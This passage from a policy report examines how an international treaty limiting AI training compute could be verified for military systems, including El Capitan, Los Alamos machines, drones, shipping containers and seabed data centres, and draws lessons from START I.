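If Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, a national centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a serious gap in a treaty even if it held less than 1% of the world's total.

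### Owner and user

Much military AI work runs on companies' machines. A treaty would cover those machines if it exempted only the chips that armed forces own, but not if it exempted all the chips they use.

| Chips | Exempt if the military owns them? | Exempt if the military uses them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal sites built for the government | Yes | Yes |
| A company's classified cloud region | No | Yes, for military customers |
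| A commercial data centre on leased Army land | No | Only while it does military work |
| The Monterey machine | Depends on who holds title | Mostly |

An exemption by owner would be easier to check, since sales records and leases show who owns a chip. But it would leave Amazon's top-secret region open to inspection, and the intelligence agencies that rent it would object as strongly as if they owned it. Governments could also escape the treaty by buying the chips they now rent. The distinction between government and private ownership is already blurred, since the department calls the $46 billion request "sovereign" infrastructure, but part of it would fund facilities that contractors own and operate.

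Exempting chips based on who uses them would protect agencies' secrets wherever they keep them. But a cloud company can move a customer's work between machines in minutes, so which chips are exempt could change from hour to hour. The exemption would also invite broad claims about who counts as a military user. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department defended AI data centres facing a pollution lawsuit in Mississippi by arguing that national security required them. Iran took a similar view during its war with the United States that year, when it aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Stanley.

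## Can a classified supercomputer be told apart from AI training?

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its weapons laboratories rely on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer runs those simulations on tens of thousands of chips that can also train AI models. An inspector who could not look inside the machine would have no reliable way to tell whether it was running simulations or training AI.

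Scher and colleagues want inspectors to first determine whether chips are training an AI model or running one that is already trained. A weapons simulation does neither, and its owner has stronger reasons than most to refuse closer inspection.

### How much AI could El Capitan train?

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 MI300A chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor and a GPU in one package. The data sheet from their maker, AMD (2025), gives a 16-bit speed of 980.6 trillion FLOP/s, almost the same as the H100's 989 trillion. The conversion is therefore:

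44,544 × 980.6 ÷ 989 ≈ 44,200 H100-equivalents

That is about 2,800 times the 16-chip threshold. At the rate used earlier, El Capitan could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 6.4 hours. Using 16-bit numbers at half its peak speed, it would need about nine months to match the largest training runs known when the draft appeared.

Sources differ even on the number of chips. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 45,056 as of November 2025 and notes that the machine started with one cabinet fewer. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which accompanies a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists 11,340,000 cores. TOP500 counts 252 cores per MI300A, which implies 45,000 chips. The differences probably come from the added cabinet and from counting at different dates. But the laboratory's figure and Lockwood's differ by 512 chips, which is 32 times the threshold, so inspectors would have to count the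 chips themselves.

El Capitan is much slower at its official work than these figures suggest. Its peak speed with 64-bit numbers, which simulations traditionally use, is about an eighth of its 16-bit peak.

### What an inspector could measure

Weapons simulations and AI training usually use a supercomputer differently. A weapons simulation divides a warhead into a great many small cells and calculates, for each tiny step in time, how heat, pressure and material move between them. AI training passes a batch of data through a model, works out how each parameter should change to improve the result, makes the changes and repeats the process with the next batch.

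| | Weapons simulation | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Mostly 64-bit | 16-bit or less |
| Traffic between chips | Mostly between chips that hold neighbouring cells | Regular exchanges that combine results from every chip |
| Memory | Chips often wait for data | Chips reuse each piece of data many times |
| Power | Changes with the stage of the problem | Often rises and falls in step across the cluster |
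| Job length | Hours to months | Hours to months |

Traffic between servers is probably the most informative sign inspectors could measure from outside the chips. They could tap the cables and look for the regular exchanges that training needs. However, some steps in a simulation also combine numbers from every chip. A cheat could also split a model by layers, so that each chip mostly passes its results to the next one, much as neighbouring cells do in a simulation. Proving from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. At Livermore, the traffic itself would be classified.

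In principle, memory use distinguishes simulation from AI training well. El Capitan reaches 1,809 quadrillion FLOP/s on Linpack, the TOP500's main test, but only 17.4 quadrillion on HPCG, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). HPCG resembles many scientific programs more closely because it constantly fetches scattered data. A machine that usually runs at about 1% of its Linpack speed is unlikely to be training a large model. However, the MI300A's main memory is in the same package as the processor, so inspectors would have no external cable to tap and would have to rely on the chip's own counters, which the laboratory controls. Chips running chatbots also spend much of their time waiting for memory while generating answers, so memory use would not distinguish simulation from inference.

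Power is the easiest to measure, because a meter can sit outside the computer room. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts on Linpack and 34.8 at its peak, according to Lockwood. A meter can show that a machine was off or nearly idle, which puts an upper bound on how much training it could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates identifying the job from its power draw as likely difficult against a state that is trying to deceive, since extra calculations can easily disguise the draw. Inspectors might be able to do it if the owner let them see the code for a while, so that they could learn the power pattern of each kind of job.

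Job length is the weakest sign of AI training. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes three-dimensional simulation campaigns that last months, as the largest AI training runs do. A banned run could finish in an afternoon, and the owner could also save its progress and spread it over several nights.

Several weak signs together might make a strong one, but the machine is so large that inspectors have little room for error. The usual method is to account for the work the chips did and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A banned run could take 6.4 hours on El Capitan, which is 0.07% of a year. Inspectors who had correctly explained 99.9% of the machine's time over a year would still have nearly nine hours unexplained, enough for such a run.

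Whether a weapons supercomputer can be told apart from an AI cluster depends partly on how small a training run the treaty tries to stop. The task would be much easier if the treaty restricted only larger runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of El Capitan for 26 days, or 7% of a year, and fairly crude monitoring might detect that.

### The precision test

Number precision seems at first to be the clearest difference. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. A simulation feeds each result into the next step, so small rounding errors can grow until the answer is useless. AI training makes many small, approximate adjustments and tolerates low precision well.

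Inspectors cannot see from outside which number format a chip is using, so they would again need the chip's counters or the code. If they had counters they trusted, they might treat heavy 64-bit work as simulation and heavy 8-bit work as AI.

The Ozaki scheme undermines that test. It is a family of methods for getting accurate answers out of low-precision hardware, and the original version works like long multiplication. Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers, and the problem is 1,234 × 5,678. The program splits each number into two pieces, multiplies every pair of pieces, and adds the results with the right number of zeros:

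12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000

12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, worth 284,000

34 × 78 = 2,652

Total: 7,006,652

The answer is exact, although the chip multiplied only numbers of one or two digits. But the number of small multiplications grows with the square of the number of pieces.

A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders. To multiply 23 by 31, the program can divide both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and keep only the remainders. For each divisor, it multiplies the two remainders, divides the result by that divisor again, and keeps the new remainder. This gives 6, 9 and 11. The only whole number below 1,001 (7 × 11 × 13) that leaves those remainders is 713, the right answer. Longer numbers need more divisors, but the work grows roughly in line with the number of divisors instead of its square. A real program multiplies whole tables of numbers this way, and multiplying tables is the operation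 AI chips do fastest.

Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, argues that 8-bit units could do most of the matrix arithmetic in scientific computing this way. Matsuoka directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, a Japanese supercomputing centre. By his figures, each 64-bit operation takes about 37 operations at 8 bits. This can still be faster on new AI chips, because their makers have cut the 64-bit hardware and added so much 8-bit hardware.

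| Chip | Built-in 64-bit speed | Emulated 64-bit speed | 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 123 | | 1,961 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | up to 135 | 5,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | about 200 | 17,500 |

The speeds are in trillion FLOP/s. The 135 for the B300 is Matsuoka's theoretical ceiling, while the 200 for Rubin is Nvidia's figure. Emulation is much faster than the built-in hardware on both chips, so a laboratory that has them has a strong reason to use it. Nvidia says it has added the method to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic. Matsuoka also reports that the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate simulation on AI hardware.

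A weapons simulation on such a machine could spend much of its time on 8-bit matrix multiplication, which would look like AI training to a monitor that counts operations. A lack of 64-bit hardware is also becoming an unreliable sign that a machine is for AI. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes how to multiply matrices accurately on chips with no 64-bit units, by replacing the remaining 64-bit steps with integer arithmetic.

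Emulation has limits that matter for weapons work. Matsuoka finds that it is not yet worthwhile for multiplying a sparse matrix, one made up mostly of zeros, by a single column of numbers. The gain is also small for the three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in physics codes. On a B300, the emulated transform takes 63 to 87 milliseconds for a grid of 1,024 cells on each side, only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the chip's weak 64-bit units. The chip's memory would allow about 13 milliseconds. AMD, which sells chips with strong 64-bit hardware, is more critical. TechBriefly (2026) quotes its representative Malaya as saying that emulation "starts to break down" in materials science and combustion codes, where small errors grow quickly, and that it needs about twice the memory.

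Los Alamos says the main bottlenecks in its weapons codes are scattered memory access and branching, which emulation helps least. Its simulations will therefore probably keep using real 64-bit units for some time, and heavy 64-bit use would give an inspector fair evidence that a simulation was running. But heavy 8-bit use would no longer be good evidence of AI, and neither pattern would rule out a training job on another part of the same machine.

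Someone with access to the code could still recognise emulation by the steps that split the numbers and put them back together, but a laboratory willing to show its code would not need the precision test.

### Weapons laboratories want both

The weapons laboratories increasingly want to run both simulations and AI on the same machine, and the draft would restrict some of that AI work.

When El Capitan opened, HPE (2024), which built the machine with AMD, announced that Livermore intended to use AI models for "classified and unclassified workloads". A description of the machine republished by the Livermore Chamber, the local business association, mentions AI assistants trained on classified data. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three nuclear weapons laboratories.

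Los Alamos has gone further with Mission, a machine that will do only classified work. It has three parts:

- Ranger will use ordinary processors, with no GPUs, for the most complex simulations.
- Sandstone will use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs both to train AI models and to run medium-sized simulations.
- Starlight will use the same GPUs, linked in groups of 72, to run finished AI models and some simulations.

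The laboratory planned for Starlight to arrive in November 2026 and the other two parts in September 2027, and for classified work to start in March 2028. One Rubin chip equals 8.8 H100s in 8-bit speed, so a 72-chip Starlight rack equals about 640 H100s, or 40 times the threshold.

Los Alamos says Sandstone will train models with more than 500 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a common rule of thumb is to use at least 20 tokens per parameter. If a 500-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, then:

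6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion tokens = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 30 times the size the draft would ban. The laboratory may want to do something smaller, such as adapting a model that a company has already trained. The draft's limit on post-training would allow it to do that with about 33 billion tokens, or some 25 billion words, which might well be enough.

The Energy Department's civilian machines are moving the same way. Doudna, the next flagship at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will combine large simulations with AI training and inference on Rubin chips, according to NVIDIA (2026). A single cabinet of these chips can do 7 quintillion AI operations per second, 1,400 times the 5 quadrillion 64-bit operations it can do. A laboratory that buys one for physics therefore also gets a large amount of AI computing capacity.

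A laboratory therefore could not honestly declare that its machine does no AI training. It would have to declare how much training the machine does, and inspectors would have to check that amount. For some jobs, even the amount would be hard to state. In an AI-assisted simulation, a small trained model replaces the slowest part of the physics calculation, and the laboratory may retrain that model while the simulation runs.

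### Limiting the hardware

If inspectors cannot identify a job by watching, they could try to make the machine incapable of the forbidden one.

A treaty could require the owner to disable the low-precision units. The laboratory would lose most of its AI work, and a Rubin chip, which uses those units to emulate 64-bit arithmetic, would drop from about 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second to its built-in 33 trillion. Disabling them would also do little to prevent training on a machine the size of El Capitan, because AI can train on 64-bit numbers, though less efficiently. Using only its 64-bit matrix units, at half their peak speed, El Capitan could still finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four days.

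Another option, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising for AI data centres, is to limit the links between chips. In their example, 128 chips keep fast connections to one another, but their connection to everything else is so slow that it can carry only text. The chips can then answer users' questions but cannot join thousands of others in a training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough. Inspectors would not need to see any code, which should appeal to a secretive owner.

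Link limits would severely hamper a weapons laboratory. The largest simulations divide a model of one warhead among much of the machine's chips, which must exchange data at every step. Limiting groups to 128 chips would split El Capitan into 348 groups, none of which could run such a simulation. Each group could still complete a banned training run by itself in about three months, so the draft's thresholds would require much smaller groups. Just two linked Rubin chips would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Link limits might suit a system like Starlight if it only ran trained AI models, but Los Alamos also plans to use it for simulations that need its fast links.

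### Checking the declared work

The owner could declare each job and let a trusted party re-run parts of it, instead of restricting the machine. Scher and Thiergart would do the re-runs in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, but they call such a data centre "a tall order".

An owner doing ordinary AI work would have to hand over a valuable model for checking, but Livermore would have to hand over the programs and data that describe how American warheads work. It could submit only its AI jobs and withhold the simulations, but a cheat could then label a training run as a simulation. Sampling does not solve this problem, because inspectors most need to sample the jobs that the laboratory most wants to keep secret. Even with full cooperation, Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

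A secure device attached to each chip could do some of this checking on site. The design with the most support, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and report only whether they matched. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. El Capitan would need about 45,000 of these devices, and the laboratory would have to let a device approved by a rival government read memory that holds weapons data.

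None of these checks is ready for use in a weapons laboratory, and Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first.

### Separate machines

The remaining option is to keep AI chips and simulation hardware in different halls. Inspectors would monitor the AI hall and check only that the other hall contained no AI chips. Export controls already make a similar legal distinction by defining which chips count as AI chips.

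There is now good evidence that simulation can do without GPUs. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, took first place in the TOP500 ranking from El Capitan in June 2026 and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its test results, reported by IT-Online, suggest that it uses only ordinary processors. It also beats El Capitan on the HPCG benchmark, by 22 quadrillion FLOP/s to 17.4 quadrillion. On Linpack it does about 52 billion operations per watt, against roughly 60 billion for El Capitan, so it needs only modestly more electricity for the same work. Los Alamos has also chosen ordinary processors for its hardest simulations, though for speed rather than to help inspectors.

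A laboratory that gave up GPUs would lose more speed on the simpler simulations that suit them. Los Alamos expects Ranger to be a little over three times as fast as its present machine across the full range of the laboratory's work, and Sandstone to be 13 times as fast on simulations of a single kind of physics. The figures are for different jobs, but they suggest that simulations suited to GPUs would run at very roughly a quarter of the speed without them. The laboratory would also lose the close coupling of simulation and AI that Mission is meant to provide. Livermore would have to replace El Capitan, which cost $600 million according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025).

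Separation is also flawed because ordinary processors can train AI too. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the LineShine supercomputer a theoretical 64-bit peak of 2.736 quintillion FLOP/s. The draft's formula multiplies speed by the number of bits, which makes LineShine equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. On a test that allows lower precision, it reached 7.92 quintillion FLOP/s. If it could train a model at that rate, which is optimistic, it would finish a banned training run in a day and a half.

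Under the draft's thresholds, inspectors would therefore need access to the simulation hall too, and the laboratory would gain little by separating simulation from AI work. A treaty aimed only at much larger runs could leave that hall closed. Even at its best rate, LineShine would need about five months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a power meter on the wall might be enough to guard against that. Under such a treaty, Ranger could stay private, but Los Alamos would have to open Sandstone and Starlight to inspection as AI clusters, whatever else they were running.

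## What about military computing that moves?

Armed forces also carry AI chips in drones, trucks, aircraft and ships, and a rule about declared buildings is hard to apply to them. A drone's chip is far too weak to train a large model, but a shipping container can hold a rack of data-centre chips that could, in about two months, exceed the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A workable treaty would probably have to treat the two differently, and the draft's definitions don't distinguish between them.

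### From drones to containers

The smallest systems carry a single module, a circuit board that combines an ordinary processor, AI hardware and memory. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets without a pilot. The fastest Orin module is about 7% as fast as an H100.

Bigger vehicles can carry servers. The US Army's TITAN, a truck-mounted station built by Palantir, uses AI to help find targets in data from satellites and other sensors. Armies and navies rarely publish chip counts for such systems, but a server's weight and power draw give a rough idea of how many would fit. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. A large truck or patrol aircraft could carry one, and a warship could carry several racks of them.

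Containerised data centres are the largest class of mobile military computing. Microsoft introduced one in 2020, and Amazon began offering one to the Defense Department in 2023. The movable units in the Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan would draw up to a megawatt each, enough to power roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents.

Armed forces want computing that moves with them because they cannot count on reaching a distant data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that electronic warfare substantially reduces the range and usefulness of remotely piloted weapons that depend on radio signals. Delay is also a problem. A question sent to a data centre through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes about half a second to return an answer, and in that time a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers nearly 150 metres. Transmitting can also reveal the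 sender's position, so a submarine or a field headquarters may need to stay silent for long periods.

### Eleven drones in a storeroom

Under the draft, a cluster needs a declared facility if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, a module for robots and other machines, shows how differently the two tests can work. It has 128 gigabytes of memory and a speed of about 517 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. (Nvidia advertises a figure four times as high, but that is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many zeros, which the draft does not allow.) By the draft's formula:

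517 trillion × 8 ÷ 15,824 trillion ≈ 0.26 H100-equivalents

16 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 61, so the 62nd module passes the speed test

1,280 ÷ 128 = 10, so the 11th module passes the memory test

| Hardware | Memory (GB) | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Units needed to pass on speed | Units needed to pass on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 | 0.07 | 231 | 21 |
| Jetson T5000 | 128 | 0.26 | 62 | 11 |
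| GB200 NVL72 rack | about 13,400 | 182 | 1 | 1 |

Chips that are "physically co-located" count together even if they aren't connected, so eleven drones with T5000 modules, switched off in the same storeroom, would need a declared facility. In flight, the drones could count as a cluster if they shared work by radio, however slow the link.

It is hard to see what this would achieve. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training, in which small groups of chips in different places work on one model. But eleven T5000s are only about as fast as three H100s. Even with data-centre links between them, they would need about 11 years to complete a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP.

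One way to avoid this problem is to argue that the modules' memory does not count toward the draft's limit on "accelerator memory". An H100's 80 gigabytes serve only the AI chip, whereas a Jetson's AI hardware shares its memory with the ordinary processor. The draft is unclear on whether shared memory counts. If shared memory were excluded, El Capitan's MI300A chips, which also share their memory, would fall outside the memory test too, though not the speed test.

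An annex could instead count memory by how fast it delivers data. A T5000 moves about 273 gigabytes per second and an H100 about 3,350, so eleven T5000 modules together move less data per second than one H100. Counting memory this way would exempt the storeroom and still cover El Capitan. Chip makers might respond by pairing fast processors with large amounts of slow memory, but the speed test would cover those chips.

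The annex would also have to define an AI chip, which the draft leaves open, and say whether equipment in storage is "co-located". Several other provisions fit drones badly as well:

- Article V's 14-day notice for moving AI chips is not limited to covered clusters, so an ordinary deployment of a drone unit could need approval.
- An attack drone destroys its chip whenever it hits its target, which would break the rule against destroying chips without oversight.
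- Article VI would have monitors follow each new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. A chip built into a missile never gets there.

These doubts don't apply to the GB200 NVL72, which the draft lists as covered. An NVL72 that an army puts in a container is still a covered cluster, even if it only runs a trained model for a headquarters.

### Could mobile computing train a large model?

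In the simplest method of training, the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, held as 16-bit numbers, each exchange involves about 200 gigabytes of corrections. Sending them once would take:

- 4.4 hours over a military radio link of 100 megabits per second
- 64 seconds over the 25-gigabit link at which the draft starts treating separate sites as one cluster
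- about a fifth of a second over the links inside a GB200 NVL72

The radio exchanges alone would take five years in a run of 10,000 steps. Developers can make the exchanges smaller and less frequent, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will become nearly as efficient as training in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Drones on a mission are still poorly suited to training, because they have little power to spare and may lose contact at any moment.

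The crew of a parked container, by contrast, can plug it into the power grid and a fibre network, making it a small data centre that is easy to move. One AI Arsenal unit could complete a banned training run in 12 days, but it would need about 16 years to match the largest training runs known when the draft appeared, and ten linked units would need more than a year and a half. Mobile computing is therefore a serious problem for a treaty with limits as low as the draft's, but a much smaller one for a treaty aimed only at the largest models.

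Drones could also contribute computing power if technicians removed their modules and wired them together in a hall. An army with 100,000 drones, each carrying a T5000, would own about 26,000 H100-equivalents. The combined machine would be slow and awkward, but about 3,800 modules would match the raw speed of one AI Arsenal unit. Spare modules in a warehouse are easier to use this way than modules already in the field.

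### Ships and the seabed

A ship has more room and power than a truck. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts alone and about 150 with their servers and network equipment. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier's engines deliver some 194 megawatts to its propellers, so its two reactors produce enough energy in principle. But the steam turbines that drive the propellers don't generate electricity. A navy would have to rebuild the engine rooms, and the ship could hardly move while the chips were running. Russia's floating nuclear power station, the Akademik Lomonosov, already produces electricity, but only about 70 megawatts, which by the same estimate is enough for some 47,000 H100s and their supporting equipment.

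A navy that gave up a carrier for this purpose would attract attention, so smaller clusters are more plausible. An ordinary warship could run a few hundred H100s, enough to break the draft's limits within weeks or months. No inspector could reach the ship in mid-ocean within the 12 hours the draft suggests.

A seabed data centre does not move once installed, but it offers some of the same concealment. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, and its servers failed at about an eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese firm Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. A site for 100,000 H100s would be far larger than either project. Teague and colleagues think it would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, and they could not independently verify that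 any capsule that large has operated.

Undersea cables already carry far more electricity than such a project would need, and cold water removes heat well. The main obstacle is repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Fixing them often means unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre connector by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. The nitrogen inside Microsoft's capsule probably helped its servers last, but Teague and colleagues do not expect a gentler atmosphere to reduce faults in the optical links. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but that would take a lot of money and time. Ships have an advantage over the seabed here because their crews could make the repairs.

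Once running, a seabed site would be hard to find:

- Its heat would probably disappear into natural temperature changes at the surface, except in shallow or calm water.
- Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make similar sounds.
- Satellites cannot see a capsule 35 metres down.

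Construction is much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Repair vessels would also have to keep returning. A site finished before a treaty took effect could avoid being spotted during construction, but the repair visits could still expose it. Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building would be easier, so seabed sites probably deserve some surveillance but not a large share of a treaty's inspection budget.

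### Why rules for weapons are harder than counting chips

Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules for data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, even then.

The main reason is that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. To confirm that a drone's AI could not fire its weapon, inspectors would have to study the drone's electronics, and they might learn how to jam or deceive it. They would also have to trust that nothing changed after they left, even though a software update could replace the approved model in minutes.

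The alternatives have serious drawbacks for a military owner. A chip could enforce the rules by slowing down or stopping when the AI broke them, but few commanders would accept a weapon that might shut down in battle. A drone could instead keep a sealed log for inspectors to check after the fighting. But a long mission could produce more data than the drone can store, and human reviewers would still learn about the force's operations and equipment.

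These objections apply most strongly to rules about how a weapon's AI behaves. Verifying a consolidation treaty means finding out how many chips a force has and whether it has pooled them, which is simpler and involves fewer secrets. This information is still sensitive, because a full count of drone modules would show roughly how many drones a force could put in the air, and a record of their movements would show where it expected to fight.

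### How START I handled mobile missiles

Nuclear arms control has covered weapons that their owners need to keep moving. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, including Soviet missiles on trucks and trains. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives the rules in detail.

The treaty allowed each side up to 6,000 warheads on its deployed missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile missiles. A mobile launcher came under the treaty's limits when it first left the factory. Each deployed launcher was counted as holding a missile, and each missile as carrying a set number of warheads for its type, so the parties could calculate the total without opening each missile.

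The treaty was particularly strict about spares. Each side could keep no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and 110 spare launchers. These could be kept only at listed kinds of site, such as factories, storage depots and repair shops, or in transit between them for no more than 30 days. A base's maintenance facility could hold no more than two spare launchers for each type of missile at that base.

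When its holdings changed, each side had to tell the other. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, the notice included the missile's unique identifier and the coordinates of any relevant deployment area, the region where truck-mounted launchers operated. The other side learned which missiles existed and where they belonged, but did not get a continuous record of each truck's position. Each side could also ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open so satellites could count them.

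The treaty banned some kinds of mobility altogether. It allowed no launchers on the seabed, and no ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres on any vessel other than a submarine.

Like a missile launcher, a container of AI chips is large, expensive and easy to number, and an army is unlikely to own thousands of them. A drone module, by contrast, fits in a hand, and an army may buy a hundred thousand. Drones with one module and drones with four might also look identical from above, so a rule assigning each drone type a fixed number of modules would depend on inspectors opening a sample.

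### Four ways to write the rule

| Rule | What the force would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small systems | Little or nothing | Owner could pool exempt chips |
| Cap the total | One overall figure | Inspectors could not confirm the figure without more access |
| List the chips but not their locations | Number and type of chips | A listed chip could be doing anything |
| Assign a home base and display the chips there periodically | Number, type and usual location | Chips could do prohibited work between displays |

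Exempting small systems is the most practical way to treat drones and missiles. The dividing line could be one H100-equivalent, the level above which Scher and colleagues' commentary would have governments watch sales. A treaty could exempt any module below that speed while it is installed in a weapon and still limit spares, as START I did. The draft's ban on rotating small groups of chips among sites to avoid monitoring could stay unchanged.

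A total cap would have to be very low to work by itself. A force allowed 1,000 mobile H100-equivalents could gather them in one place and break the draft's training limit as quickly as an AI Arsenal unit could. Those chips would take more than three years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a cap of that size would suit a treaty with a higher training limit.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to list containers without recording their locations. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and seal the container. The owner could then take it anywhere, while sensors inside sent encrypted evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were being used within the rules. If the signals stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

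They call the idea highly speculative. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, see when each container's sensors registered it, and work out where the containers were. Crews could not repair a broken chip without breaking the seal, and a ship keeping radio silence could not send the signals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a related method, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to distant servers. This method also requires a connection, and anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses.

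Home bases need less new technology. Each container would have a number and a declared base, and would have to return there for inspection within a set time. The treaty could base that limit on how much training the container could do while away. At the rate used earlier, about 390 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, the limit START I set for a transit. A container with one GB200 NVL72, equivalent to 182 H100s, would need 64 days, so it could not finish the run in a 30-day absence. An AI Arsenal unit with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to return within 12 days.

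The calculation is less reassuring if a force starts from a trained model, because the same GB200 rack would reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in a little over six days. The owner could also pause a run before each inspection and resume it afterwards, or link several containers between inspections. Inspectors would therefore need some record of what the chips had done, such as a log of their power use, stored in a sealed meter that transmits nothing.

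Harack and colleagues suggest a way to divide computing work that might make such absences less worrying. If both sides thought that developing new AI was the main threat to the balance of power, they could limit containers to inference and keep all major development at large sites with known locations. If one side broke the agreement, the other could attack its development sites, but some of the computing each side needed to fight would survive a first strike. A military owner might accept that arrangement more readily than a requirement to keep every container in a declared building. Each side would still have to check that the other's inference containers were not training models. It would probably have to do without that check in a war, when both sides would want to disperse their containers for months.

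## Could an undeclared military cluster be found?

Foreign searchers would probably find a military cluster of a million H100-equivalents, but would have little chance of spotting a cluster of a hundred from the outside. Between those sizes, the odds depend on how hard the owner tries to hide the cluster and what evidence the searchers can get.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the size below which each detection method stops working. If nobody is hiding it, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, is mostly detectable. A site with 1,000 is hard to detect, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward sign. They conclude that searchers cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owners are hiding them, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

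Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's training limit. As calculated earlier, 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete the draft's banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years for 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would need about four months for 10^26 FLOP. Enforcing the draft's limits therefore requires finding clusters that searchers cannot identify from satellite images, while a treaty with a higher limit could still work if searchers missed some of them.

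Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, so their estimates are probably optimistic for military sites, where legal and sovereignty obstacles are greatest.

### Cooling equipment in satellite images

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it usually sits outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how researchers look for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three.

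Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document gave almost the same capacity. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, its model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

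This evidence weakens as clusters shrink, because smaller ones use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

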